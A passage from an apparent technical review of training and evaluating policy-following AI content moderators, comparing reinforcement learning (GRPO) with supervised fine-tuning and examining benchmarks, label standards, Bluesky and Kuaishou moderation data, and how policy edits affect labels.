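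Another experiment trained models under a single policy and tested them under all five. Supervised fine-tuning on L1, where the correct answer is always "safe", produced a model that always answered "safe", with a perfect score on L1 and zero on the rest. GRPO on L1 changed the scores on the other policies little, and Piao and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning overfits less. But accuracy on L1 rose only from 47.5 to 50.0 per cent, so the model may have kept its other abilities because GRPO hardly changed it. Training on L5 gave a similar result. Supervised fine-tuning raised F1 on that policy from 70.3 to 84.4, while GRPO raised it to 72.9.

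### How much the training policies varied

The GRPO stage used *LlavaGuard*'s training set, which contains different policies. *LlavaGuard* shows four unsafe images for which its model changes its decision when the default policy is replaced by one that permits the content. The base model, Llava, mostly gives the same answer under both policies.

The variation is limited, however. Piao and colleagues describe *LlavaGuard*'s policies as a fixed set of nine categories, in which a user can exempt a category or adjust its rules but can't add one. A model could handle much of this variation by checking whether the policy lists a category as forbidden or permitted. That wouldn't help it apply an exception based on a post's purpose or a category it has never encountered. Piao and colleagues don't report how many training images appear with opposite labels, so f is unknown.

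One of their examples suggests that the model doesn't always reason from the policy it receives. The policy allows museum displays of weapons, and SafeGuard-VL correctly accepts a photograph of an antique revolver. Its explanation mentions the museum setting, but also rules out "sabotage" and "promotion of helplessness", which don't appear in the rule printed beside it.

### PolicyShiftGuard and its benchmark

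*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test. Its benchmark has 2,000 cases built from 265 images, and 262 of those images should be blocked in some cases and allowed in others. The benchmark covers seven categories, including violence, privacy and regulated goods. Each prompt contains one policy per category, and the model should block the image if any of these policies forbids it.

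To produce the labels, three vision-language models answered simple questions about each image, such as whether it contained alcohol. A majority vote settled disagreements. A program then applied each policy's rule to the answers, so a developer can trace a reversed label to a particular condition in the rule. People who saw the image and the policies but not the labels agreed with the labels 88 to 90 per cent of the time. When shown the labels, they judged 95 per cent of the cases reasonable.

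Half the cases use 16 policies that also appear in PolicyShiftGuard's training, and half use 12 new ones. A reversed pair counts toward the paired score only if both decisions are right. The score is averaged first over the pairs for each image and category, then over these groups, so that an image with many policies doesn't dominate the result.

| Model | Known policies: F1 | Known policies: paired score | New policies: F1 | New policies: paired score |
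|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.0 | 9.5 | 12.1 | 0.0 |
| SafeGuard-VL, GRPO without SFT | 62.5 | 6.3 | 39.5 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 61.7 | 32.1 | 37.1 | 22.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 42.7 | 57.8 | 48.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 67.0 | 45.4 | 74.2 | 55.9 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 85.6 | 79.0 | 47.8 | 50.5 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.8 | 73.8 | 67.0 | 70.4 |

Only PolicyShiftGuard was trained on the "known" policies. SafeGuard-VL's result is the clearest evidence about the label-match reward. GRPO raised its average F1 from 20.6 to 51.0, but its average paired score fell from 4.8 to 4.0. It had learned to block more images without learning to block them under the right policies. Always answering "block" gives an F1 of about 67 when half the cases should be blocked. Song and colleagues did not test the complete version with captions.

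### Comparing two policies for one image

Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard without reinforcement learning. It starts from Qwen2.5-VL and answers with only "false", or "true" and a category number. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 examples, with the order and labels of the policies shuffled so that the model can't rely on their position. The second uses 1,908 matched pairs, in which one policy blocks an image and another permits it. For each pair, part of the training loss is

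max(0, m − [s(block | blocking policy) − s(block | permitting policy)])

Here s is the model's score for answering "block", and m is the margin by which the first score should exceed the second. If m is 1 and the scores are 2.0 and 1.8, the loss is 0.8. A model that ignores the policy gives both cases the same score, so its loss is always m. Because the comparison uses scores instead of GRPO's sampled answers, the model can learn from it even when it blocks the image both times.

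The 7B model's average F1 was 76.9 when the second stage of training included this comparison, and 59.2 when it used the same pairs as separate examples.

Most of the ability, though, seems to have come from the first stage, supervised fine-tuning on data full of reversals. After that stage, the 7B model already had paired scores of 83.1 on known policies and 57.5 on new ones. The second stage lowered the score on known policies by 9 points and raised it on new ones by 13. Part of that gain made up for a loss in the first stage, where shuffling the policies had lowered the score on new policies by 9.7 points.

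Song and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a version that writes out its reasoning. A wrong decision earned −3, and a correct "block" with the wrong category earned −2. A fully correct answer earned 2, which a judge model adjusted to between 1.25 and 2.75 depending on whether the reasoning described the image accurately, used clauses from the prompt and matched the decision. Because the judge adjusted only fully correct answers, persuasive reasoning could not raise the reward for a wrong decision.

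Reinforcement learning raised the 7B version's average F1 from 64.0 to 64.6 and its paired score on new policies from 41.4 to 46.8, but lowered its paired score on known policies from 60.3 to 57.3. Song and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reinforcement learning are less effective for this task. However, their comparison changes several things at once. The final PolicyShiftGuard writes no reasoning and is trained with a loss that compares policies, while the reinforcement-learning version is rewarded for each answer separately. They did not try a reward given only when the model decides correctly under both policies.

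The 7B PolicyShiftGuard model also scored higher than its untrained base (61.7 versus 48.7) on SafeEditBench, whose policies came from a different source. This suggests that it learned more than the style of its own benchmark.

### A rule turned upside down

PolicyShiftGuard-7B mostly failed on the new privacy policy, which reverses the ones used in training. Those all block pictures of identity documents and bank cards, while the new one, for an identity-verification page, blocks every image that does *not* contain such a document. PolicyShiftGuard-7B got 15.3 per cent of these cases right, compared with 51.3 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 92.0 per cent for Gemini. The privacy cases alone lowered PolicyShiftGuard-7B's accuracy on the new policies by about 11.5 points relative to Gemini's, which is more than Gemini's overall lead of 8.4 points (78.3 to 69.9 per cent).

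The paired score probably doesn't measure this failure, because computing it requires two policies with opposite decisions, and the new half of the benchmark has only one privacy policy. A model can therefore have a high paired score and still fail to change its decisions when a familiar rule is completely reversed.

Some of the pairs are also too easy. In the brands and copyright category, one new policy blocks only counterfeits, while the other also blocks logos and design sketches. Whenever their decisions differ, the second policy must be the one that blocks, so a model could get every such pair right without looking at the image. The two new violence policies are a better test because neither is always stricter. One permits real violence in news reports and blocks violence from games, and the other does roughly the opposite.

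### Supplying a policy at run time

Other developers advertise models that accept a new policy without retraining. In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) put the policy in an image moderator's prompt, so a user can add a category by describing it there. They first trained the model by supervised fine-tuning, with extra weight on the words that state the decision. They then used direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead of scoring newly generated ones.

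SafeVision was 92.0 per cent accurate on one of its developers' own two datasets and 91.3 per cent accurate on the other, 8.6 and 15.5 points above GPT-4o. These figures measure how well it sorts images into categories, not whether it would allow an image after a platform deleted the rule against it. A model can learn to apply new bans without learning to drop old ones.

During training, Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4o revise the policy when the model misclassified images that no existing category covered, then filtered the dataset under the revised text. This keeps the policy and labels consistent, but a platform whose rules come from lawyers and policy staff could hardly let a model rewrite them in response to classification errors.

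The closest example from a major laboratory handles only text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that take a developer's policy and some content, reason in writing and return a decision. OpenAI describes them as an open version of the approach behind Safety Reasoner, an internal tool trained by reinforcement learning to match expert judgments on policy-labelling tasks. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) confirms that the open models were trained to reason from a supplied policy, but doesn't specify whether that training used the same reward.

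OpenAI tested the models with several policies at once and counted a case as correct only if every decision was right.

| Model | Correct under all policies |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, before the additional training | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |

The low percentages partly reflect the scoring. If each case had five policies and errors were independent, 46.3 per cent would correspond to about 86 per cent accuracy on each policy. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies or say how often those policies require opposite decisions, so we can't tell how high a model that ignores the text could score. The test covers multiple policies at once, but it doesn't isolate the effect of changing a rule.

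OpenAI cautions that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform these models, and that the models' written reasoning may contain language that doesn't reflect the supplied policy.

### Testing the underage-drinking clause

In Song and colleagues' benchmark, the mainstream social-media policy permits alcohol, the strict wellness policy bans it, and the pharmacy policy permits a bottle on a shelf but not a person drinking. None of the benchmark's alcohol rules depends on the drinker's age.

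The wellness policy's labels can also depart from its text. The policy blocks alcohol but allows "substances in laboratory/educational settings", which could reasonably include a health ministry's poster with a beer bottle. The program that produces the labels applies the educational exemption only to medicines, so it would block the poster, and a model that followed the written exemption would be marked wrong.

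A test of the underage-drinking clause could use four versions of the policy:

| Version of the policy | Bar post | Health poster | Grandfather with a beer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause with the public-health exception | Violation | Allowed | Allowed |
| Exception deleted | Violation | Violation | Allowed |
| Whole clause deleted | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Exception reversed: only public-health campaigns break the clause | Allowed | Violation | Allowed |

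A moderator that ignores the policy can get at most eight of these twelve decisions right: two on the bar post, two on the poster and four on the grandfather. The grandfather is a control. If a moderator starts flagging him after an edit, it is reacting to something other than the clause's meaning.

Deleting the clause tests whether the moderator still enforces a rule it learned in training, but the tester first has to check whether the rest of the policy prohibits the same content. In Xiaohongshu's tree, the category above Underage Drinking also covers minors who go to nightclubs, so the bar post might remain a violation until the tester edits that definition too.

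Reversing the exception makes a good test because the new policy is neither stricter nor more lenient on these posts, though it would be an odd change for a platform to make. The bar post becomes allowed and the poster becomes a violation. A moderator has to use both the policy text and the images to get all four decisions on these posts in the first and last rows right. One that ignores the text gets two right, and so does one that ignores the images and blocks whenever a policy sounds strict.

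A moderator might also not follow the reversed rule because it conflicts with what the moderator learned about protecting minors. That would fail the test, but a platform might welcome it if the edit were a mistake. Deleting the exception is a more realistic change, and a platform would normally want its moderator to apply it the same day.

Finally, the tester should run each version in several wordings with the same meaning. Palla and colleagues found sensitivity to wording, so a single reversed decision could be due to phrasing alone. If the moderator blocks the poster under every wording that lacks the exception and allows it under every wording that includes the exception, the rule's meaning is a much more likely cause.

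## What counts as correct when the policy is vague or enforced differently

Changing a clause tests a moderator only if the tester knows the right decision under each version. Training rewards also depend on knowing the right decision, because someone has to supply the labels for a label-match reward and the criteria for a rubric. Nearly everyone would agree about the bar post, but on harder posts the right decision depends on whether "correct" means what the policy's text literally covers, what its writers meant, or what the platform's human moderators decide in practice.

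### Text, intent and practice

The table applies the underage-drinking clause, with its made-up exception for public-health campaigns, to four invented posts. The decisions in the last column are invented too.

| Post | Literal text | Authors' likely intent | Human moderators' decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifteen-year-old at a hotel bar with a mocktail | Violation | Unclear | Violation |
| A twelve-year-old sipping wine at communion | Violation | Allowed | Allowed |
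| The health ministry's poster | Allowed | Allowed | Violation |
| A brewery's "wait until you're 18" poster, with glamorous teenagers drinking | Arguably allowed | Violation | Allowed |

The clause lists being in an alcohol-related setting among its examples, so it covers the fifteen-year-old girl at the hotel bar even though her mocktail contains no alcohol. The policy's writers might object because she is imitating an adult habit, or they might approve of her ordering a drink without alcohol. The communion photograph shows a minor drinking wine, but the category above this clause is about smoking, fighting and nightclubs, so the writers were probably not thinking of churches. Human moderators in a hurry might remove the health poster because it shows a bottle and approve the brewery's poster because of its slogan.

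The policy's text is the fairest basis for a penalty because users can read it in advance. Its writers' intent is a better guide in cases nobody foresaw, but the writers may disagree with each other or may never have considered the case. Past enforcement settles many questions that the text leaves open, and platforms have huge records of it, but those records include all the mistakes.

Policy writers can state some of their intent in the policy. *RuleSafe-VL* separates rules about observable content from "justification" rules, which depend on a rationale or purpose. The public-health exception is a justification rule. A policy's stated purpose can still conflict with its specific rules. In Song and colleagues' benchmark, the principle of the pharmacy policy is to allow product display and prohibit "abuse guidance", but its list of banned content includes any act of swallowing pills. A photograph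 of a patient taking a prescribed tablet violates the list but not the principle, and the program that labels the benchmark follows the list.

### Which standard each reward uses

Label-match rewards, graded category rewards and rewards for useful explanations all use the labels to define what is correct. Labels from enforcement records reflect how the policy is enforced, labels from policy staff reflect what they intend it to mean, and labels from a program that applies the written rules reflect how the programmer understood the text. A rubric reward depends on how the rubric's author understood the policy and how the judge model applies the rubric.

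Many systems mix these standards. Li and colleagues say that Hi-Guard "learns from rules, not just data" because its prompt contains the definitions. But its reward compares the answer with a labelled path, and they acknowledge that such labels depend on how people interpret complex guidelines with subjective boundaries. If human moderators routinely approve communion photographs, Hi-Guard would lose reward for applying the definition in its prompt literally. It might learn a sensible unwritten exception for religious rites, or to give the definition little weight.

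*BLM-Guard* also mixes standards in its labels. It relies on both professional moderators' decisions and the low complaint rates of popular advertisements, so some examples are labeled harmless partly because viewers tolerated them. An exaggerated promise of income could enter the training set as acceptable because nobody complained about it. The judge model can't fully correct for this, because it receives the same labels.

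### Expert labels at Meta

Liu and colleagues treat the first few hundred labels from Meta's policy staff as ground truth, so Meta's expert labeling starts from what the staff intended. Trained reviewers then spend months extending the initial set to a few thousand labels, and each round of corrections adds several weeks.

The corrections bring the reviewers' decisions closer to the policy staff's, so the resulting labels should reflect intent better than a log of everyday decisions would. The labels may also contain rules that the written policy doesn't. If the policy staff label the communion photograph "allowed", the exception for religious rites exists only in that label, and a user whose photograph is removed under the written clause has no exception to cite.

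Expert labels are also too few to cover rare cases well. In a set of 3,000, an exception that applies to one post in a thousand would appear about three times, so one careless label would make up a third of the evidence for it.

### Where Bluesky's labels depart from its definitions

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between written policy and enforcement on Bluesky, a social network whose posts and moderation labels are public. Bluesky doesn't always remove what it labels; for example, it allows consensual adult content if the post carries the right label. The study counts a post as "unsafe" if it should carry a label such as porn, self-harm, threat or rude.

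People at Bluesky judge rudeness, intolerance and threats. For most other categories, a commercial image classifier from Hive gives each picture scores, and Bluesky's software adds a label when a score passes a fixed cut-off. The cut-off is 0.96 for self-harm and 0.90 for sexual activity. These cut-offs determine much of what Bluesky enforces, but they appear in its software, not in its community guidelines.

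Majumdar and colleagues built ModerationBench from four sets of 1,000 posts. Two of the researchers independently labelled every post using Bluesky's published definitions, and a third settled the disagreements they could not resolve.

| Set of posts | Labelled by Bluesky | Judged unsafe by annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Already labelled by Bluesky | 100% | 83.7% |
| Similar to labelled posts, but unlabelled | 0% | 34.6% |
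| From verified organisations | 0% | 0% |

The annotators judged about one in six of Bluesky's labelled posts to be safe, and nearly 35 per cent of the similar unlabelled posts to be unsafe. Majumdar and colleagues found those similar posts by searching 40 million posts for the closest unlabelled match to each labelled one, so the 35 per cent is how often a close match deserved a label and had none, not the share of all harmful posts that Bluesky misses. Among the random posts, Bluesky had labelled only about 12 per cent of the unsafe ones.

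Some of these gaps are surely mistakes. Others may reflect a deliberate choice, since a high cut-off misses more violations but raises fewer false alarms, and every label on a random post was correct. The annotators didn't rely only on the policy text either. They were the study's co-authors, not expert moderators, and they wrote extra decision rules on topics such as artistic nudity and political criticism. They also judged each post without the surrounding conversation, so they might have called a joke between friends a threat.

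The definitions leave room for disagreement. Overall, the annotators agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). But when two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, gave different labels to posts that Bluesky had labelled, two of the study's authors judged which model had made the better decision, and their kappa was only 0.27. For example, one model labelled a crude insult about Christ as intolerance and the other labelled it as rude. Where the models disagreed on whether a post was rude or safe, the two authors agreed on the better decision in only 40 per cent of cases. A label-match reward would still treat one of the models' answers as wrong.

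### Written instructions or past decisions

Majumdar and colleagues also compared two ways of giving a vision-language model a platform's standard without training it. One prompt contained about 3,000 words of written policy, made up of label definitions, Bluesky's community guidelines and detailed rules. The other contained the short label definitions, ten typical posts that Bluesky had given each label, and ten safe posts. The annotators' decisions served as the correct answers.

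| Model | Guidance | Random posts: precision / recall | Random posts: F1 | Similar unlabelled posts: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Written policy | 0.55 / 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Past decisions | 0.53 / 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Written policy | 0.42 / 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Past decisions | 0.31 / 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Written policy | 0.31 / 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
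| GPT-5.6 Terra | Past decisions | 0.27 / 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Bluesky's own system | – | 1.00 / 0.12 | 0.22 | 0 |

For the best model, the two methods performed almost equally well. Gemma and GPT-5.6 Terra caught more violations with past decisions but also raised more false alarms. The random set contained only about 25 unsafe posts, so Gemma's rise in recall from 0.67 to 0.92 amounts to about six posts. With past decisions, Gemma flagged 7.1 per cent of random posts. At that rate, it would flag about 80 million of the 1.14 billion posts that Majumdar and colleagues collected from ten months of 2025, and more than two-thirds of those flags would be wrong.

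Precedents worked best when they were typical posts for each label. Using the past cases most similar to the post under review worked much worse and led models to label too many posts as rude. This may be because the safe examples all came from verified organisations, so a sarcastic post between friends would have close matches among the violations but none among the safe posts.

The comparison between written policy and past decisions isn't clean, because the written policy partly describes how the existing system labels pictures. Bluesky doesn't publish its human moderators' detailed rules, so Majumdar and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's language model, draft rules from Hive's documentation. Adding these detailed rules still roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25 per cent. Gemma also ran faster with written instructions, processing about 49 posts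 a minute, compared with about 10 when the prompt contained example posts.

Models specialised in safety did poorly on Bluesky's rules. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on its own list of harms, had an F1 of 0.14 on random posts when given that list. Its F1 rose to 0.24 when it was given Bluesky's definitions and detailed rules instead, compared with 0.44 for the general-purpose Llama 4 Scout. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of categories makes a model hard to steer with a new policy.

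Shieldstral, a safety model from Mistral AI that accepts a different policy with each request, had an F1 of 0.13 when given all of Bluesky's policy, compared with 0.35 for a general-purpose Mistral model. It flagged 34 per cent of random posts. This is weak evidence that specialised training makes models less able to use a policy, because Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters and the other model has 24 billion. The test format may also have contributed to the false alarms. It asked Shieldstral a separate question for each of ten labels and flagged the post if any answer was yes. If each question independently had a 4 per cent chance of a false alarm, about a third of safe posts would be flagged.

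### The case for precedent

Kuaishou, the company behind *BLM-Guard*, has also built KuaiMod, a moderator that relies mainly on past cases. *VLM as Policy* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares KuaiMod to common law, in which courts follow earlier rulings, and ordinary moderation to civil law, in which judges apply a written code.

They argue that written rules can't keep up with short videos, because trends change within days and a platform needs much longer to revise its guidelines. A collection of decided cases can grow every day and settle questions that the written rules leave open. For example, nobody has to define "alcohol-related setting" if human moderators have already decided cases involving hotel bars, weddings and supermarket aisles.

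KuaiMod starts from a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on decided cases with written reasoning. It still uses a list of categories, which Kuaishou derived from its manual guidelines and expanded from 15 to more than 100 as new kinds of cases appeared. Each update goes as follows:

1. The platform collects videos that drew many reports, dislikes or negative comments, along with popular videos and ones that reviewers rated highly.
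2. It provisionally treats the unpopular videos as violations and the others as acceptable, then keeps those on which KuaiMod disagrees.
3. Human reviewers decide what the correct label is.
4. A larger model writes reasoning for that label, and direct preference optimisation trains KuaiMod to prefer the new answer to its mistaken one.

An update uses only a few hundred videos, so Kuaishou can run one daily. When users complain about a video that reviewers consider acceptable, the larger model writes an explanation of what might upset viewers and why the video doesn't break the rules.

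Lu and colleagues describe the rate of user reports as the reward, with fewer reports meaning better moderation, but the training objective they describe does not include that rate. Reports help select which videos people review again, and the reviewers' decisions determine which answers training favours. KuaiMod therefore learns how Kuaishou's reviewers judge videos that users helped to pick.

The comparison with common law is also loose because judges usually give reasons for their decisions, and later courts can ask whether those reasons apply to new facts. At Kuaishou, reviewers supply a category, and a language model that has been given the category writes the reasons. If reviewers allowed the communion photograph because it shows a religious rite, the model might instead write that the child only took a small sip. That reason would also excuse a child's small sip of beer at a party.

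### What user reports measure

Kuaishou tested KuaiMod on live traffic in two parts of its service. Reports fell by 24.34 per cent in one and 18.98 per cent in the other, which Lu and colleagues summarise as a 20 per cent reduction.

User reports are an imperfect measure of violations. People may report a video because they dislike its politics or have seen it too often, and videos with more views tend to get more reports. A video with ten million views can easily collect more than 30 reports, the minimum for Kuaishou's queue of heavily reported videos, while one with 20 viewers almost certainly can't. The bar post might reach mostly the girls' friends, who enjoy it and don't report it. The health poster might draw dozens of reports from people who notice a boy with a beer and scroll on.

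Reports fell in the live test, but this doesn't show how well KuaiMod recognised violations. KuaiMod examined only videos with more than five reports, and Kuaishou stopped promoting those it judged to be violations. Withdrawing some of these heavily reported videos at random would also have reduced reports. For example, if they would have drawn 60 per cent of later reports, withdrawing 40 per cent of them at random would reduce reports by about 24 per cent. Lu and colleagues don't report a comparison with random withdrawal.

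In Lu and colleagues' offline test, KuaiMod was 92.4 per cent accurate on 1,000 videos, compared with 82.3 per cent for the best alternative. But they kept only videos on which the annotators agreed, and they selected the acceptable ones from a queue of high-quality videos with no reports. The test therefore leaves out most of the borderline cases for which precedent is supposed to be especially useful.

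Kuaishou also uses KuaiMod's decisions to personalise recommendations. It filters out illegal and severely harmful videos but leaves some other kinds of violating video available to particular viewers. This makes sense if the aim is to avoid upsetting people, since viewers differ in what upsets them. It makes less sense for underage drinking, because the viewers who mind the bar post least may be other teenagers.

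User reports are more useful for finding cases than for scoring decisions. They can draw attention to a new kind of harm that neither the policy nor the model covers, and reviewers can then discard complaints that are only about taste. A platform using reports this way would also need to review some unreported videos, or it would miss violations that viewers enjoy.

### When a clause changes

When a policy changes, labels recorded under the old version can immediately become wrong. Suppose the platform deletes the public-health exception. The health poster is now a violation, but its recorded label is still "No Risk". If one of the moderator's four answers follows the new policy and three follow the old one, the correct answer gets a reward of 0 and the outdated ones get 1 each. Their advantages are −1.73 and +0.58 respectively, so training pushes the moderator to keep applying the deleted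 exception.

Overall accuracy may not reveal that labels are out of date after a policy edit. If the edit changes the correct label for 2 per cent of posts, a moderator that follows the new policy perfectly will score 98 per cent against the old labels, and one that ignores the edit can score 100 per cent.

Some policy edits make the old data harder to relabel than others. If the platform deletes the whole clause, it can look up every post labelled Underage Drinking and check whether another rule still covers it. Deleting the exception is harder because the "No Risk" label doesn't show why a post was allowed. The health poster has the same label as a photograph of a cat. Widening a definition, for instance by raising the cutoff for a "minor" from 18 to 20, could affect any "No Risk" post that shows a young adult.

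A platform could narrow the search by running the moderator under the old and new policies and sending experts only the posts where its decisions differ. This would fail if the moderator ignores the edited clause, because its decisions would not change. A second model, or a simple search for posts that show both alcohol and young people, could find some of the posts it missed.

A rubric is much easier to update than a labelled dataset. Policy staff could delete the criterion about public-health campaigns and give the judge model the revised rubric the same day. They would still need to know whether the judge applies it correctly. Palla and colleagues point out that checking whether a prompt conveys a policy's intent usually requires human labels or expert judgment. The platform doesn't yet have these for the new rule. A badly worded criterion can also distort the score of every trace it applies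 to, whereas one annotator's misreading affects only some of the labels in a dataset.

Policy staff could label a few hundred posts to check the judge, but which posts they label matters more than how many. Suppose they label 300 random posts, only ten of which depend on the changed rule, and the judge gets nine of those ten right. Its true accuracy on the new rule could plausibly be between about 55 and nearly 100 per cent. If all 300 posts depended on the rule and the judge got 90 per cent right, the margin of error would be about three percentage points.

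If the platform can't find enough real posts, it could write artificial ones, as Ahmed and colleagues did when they trained without real misleading advertisements. Whoever writes the examples then decides what the new clause means. A system like KuaiMod would instead wait for human reviewers to decide real cases under the new rule. But those cases have to appear and attract attention first, and until then the model's training on tens of thousands of older decisions still biases it towards the old rule.

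## What reinforcement learning adds to supervised fine-tuning

After a policy change, a platform may have only a few hundred correct labels for some time. Supporters of reinforcement learning argue that when labels are this scarce, training a moderation model on rewards leads to better decisions than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same labels and policy text.

The simplest form of SFT trains the model to output the label. Another trains it on reasoning traces from a larger model, which contain knowledge that the labels don't. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model writes several answers to each post, a program keeps those whose decision matches the label, and the model trains on them. This is the closest alternative to GRPO with a label-match reward because both methods use the same information. However, GRPO also learns from the wrong answers, and it samples new answers from the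 model throughout training, as the model improves.

A fair comparison would hold these things equal:

- the starting model and the policy text in its prompt;
- the posts and their labels, including how carefully people made the labels;
- the effort spent on tuning each method and, if possible, the computing time;
- whether the model writes a reasoning trace at test time, and how the tester sets the cut-off for a violation.

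Each method also needs several training runs, since a single run can be lucky.

### Meta's results with a few hundred labels

The strongest evidence for the claim in moderation comes from Meta, where Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B by SFT on increasing amounts of data for each of three tasks, then added a GRPO stage. They also ran GRPO on the base model without SFT. The GRPO stage used 661 examples on the first task and 200 on the third. Their main measure was recall at 90 per cent precision, which is the share of violations the model catches when the cut-off is set so that nine in ten flags are correct.

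GRPO alone, trained on a few hundred examples, often matched or beat SFT on tens of thousands. After SFT on a few thousand examples, GRPO typically added 5 to 15 points of recall. This gain shrank as the SFT data grew into the tens of thousands.

Liu and colleagues attribute the shrinking gain to heavy SFT, which they say ties the model to learned patterns and leaves it little room to explore. This is plausible because GRPO needs varied answers. If a model gives the same decision to a post 98 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of groups of eight answers will be unanimous and provide no training signal. But gains would also shrink if both methods were approaching the best score the labels allow.

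The comparison doesn't control for label quality. Liu and colleagues describe the GRPO examples as high-quality and sampled in the same way as their ground-truth set, but say nothing similar about the SFT data. At 300 labels a week, a realistic pace for Meta's expert reviewers, 20,000 would take more than a year, so the large SFT sets probably came from a cheaper source. Some of GRPO's apparent efficiency may therefore come from better labels. SFT on the same 661 examples would show whether it does, but they don't describe trying this. They also don't say which of their rewards they used here, so a judge model may have contributed to the result.

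The result is still useful to the many platforms that have a small set of carefully made labels and a large set of doubtful ones.

### Batch size and computing

GRPO's results depend heavily on its settings, including the effective batch size, which is the number of samples behind each update to the model. On Meta's first task, recall at 90 per cent precision was 0.18 with an effective batch size of 128, 0.81 with 1,024, and 0.85 with 2,048 or 4,096. A developer who compared SFT with GRPO at a batch size of 128 would have concluded that reinforcement learning barely works. Liu and colleagues recommend an effective batch size of at least 1,024.

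The large gain from bigger groups on the same task may partly be the same effect. If the number of posts per update stayed constant, larger groups also meant larger batches. Liu and colleagues don't say what they held fixed.

Performance stayed low with 0.6 to 1.2 billion training tokens, rose sharply at 2.4 billion and levelled off from 4.8 billion. If those runs used the same 661 examples, 2.4 billion tokens is about 3.6 million per labelled post. GRPO needs fewer labels partly because it uses much more computing time on each one.

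### Sixty-one posts instead of 677

Liu and colleagues then asked which labels GRPO needs. They had Qwen3-8B, a text model, answer each of 677 posts from the first task six times. They called a post "easy" if all six answers were correct, "hard" if all six were wrong, and a "disagreement" if the answers differed. Then they ran GRPO on different subsets.

| Posts used for GRPO | Area under the precision–recall curve | F1 | Interval for F1 |
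|---|---|---|---|
| 61 disagreement posts | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 to 0.89 |
| 566 easy posts | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 to 0.81 |
| 601 posts of both kinds | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.84 to 0.87 |
| All 677 posts | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.86 to 0.89 |

Training on only the 61 disagreement posts worked as well as training on the full set. GRPO learns only from groups of responses whose rewards differ, so these posts probably provided most of the training signal in the full set too.

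The published counts are inconsistent. The easy and disagreement posts total 627, which is 26 more than the 601 in the table, and adding the 76 hard posts gives 703, also 26 too many. Either 26 posts count as both easy and disagreement, or the number of easy posts should be 540. The main result is the same either way. Liu and colleagues also write that removing hard posts consistently improves performance, but removing only those posts lowered F1 by a point.

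Finding the disagreement posts doesn't require labels, only a comparison of the model's answers to the same post. A platform could run its model on 677 unlabelled posts and pay experts to label only the 61 where the answers differed. But it would then miss the model's mistakes on the 76 posts where it gave the same wrong answer every time. The health ministry's poster would be one of these if the model always flagged it.

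Liu and colleagues combine the two findings to claim that GRPO can be 100 times as data-efficient as SFT. The findings come from different models, since the SFT comparison used Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The tests may also differ. In the reward experiments, Qwen3-8B reached an F1 of 0.61 on this task with all four rewards, far below the 0.87 here.

### Choosing an answer the model could already give

Reinforcement learning might teach a moderator to make decisions it could never have made before, or only make it give its better answers more often. Liu and colleagues tested this on their second task with two measures:

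- pass@N, or best of N, counts a post as solved if at least one of N sampled answers is correct;
- maj@N, the majority measure, counts it as solved if at least half of the N answers are correct.

With one sample, the best-of-N and majority scores both equal ordinary accuracy, which rose from 0.72 to 0.82 when GRPO was added after SFT. With 32 samples, the majority score rose from 0.77 to 0.83. The GRPO model's majority score was also much closer to the SFT model's best-of-N score than the SFT model's majority score was. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that GRPO mainly helps the model select a correct answer that it could already produce.

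The majority scores support a slightly stronger conclusion, that GRPO changed the model's usual answer on some posts. Taking a majority vote over 32 answers from the SFT model would gain about 5 of the 10 points without reinforcement learning, though it requires 32 times as many answers. The rest of the gain has to come from posts that the SFT model got wrong more often than right before GRPO.

Liu and colleagues suggest using the gap between best-of-N and single-sample accuracy as a loose upper limit on what GRPO could add. For yes-or-no decisions, this limit will often be too loose to help, because even a coin tossed five times gives the right answer at least once in 97 per cent of cases. A low best-of-N score would still help by revealing posts on which the model never gives the right answer. GRPO with a label-match reward can't learn directly from those posts, but SFT can, since it trains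 on the correct label whether or not the model would ever have produced it.

### Where supervised fine-tuning did better

In Ahmed and colleagues' study of misleading advertisements, a single model trained by GRPO with a label-match reward had an F1 of 72.44 on legitimate advertisements, compared with 75.34 for SFT. Both methods used the same examples, most of which were labeled by a larger model. Ahmed and colleagues expect noise in such labels to harm reinforcement learning in particular, and one reason to agree is that GRPO gives large advantages to rare "successes".

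The GRPO figures are inconsistent, though. The precision and recall for SFT imply that 77 per cent of the test advertisements were misleading, whichever class we calculate from. For GRPO, the share is 68 per cent calculated from one class and 82 per cent from the other, which can't both be true of one test set. The figures for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which had an F1 of 76.24, are similarly inconsistent. The three-point gap between SFT and GRPO therefore deserves little weight until somebody repeats the test.

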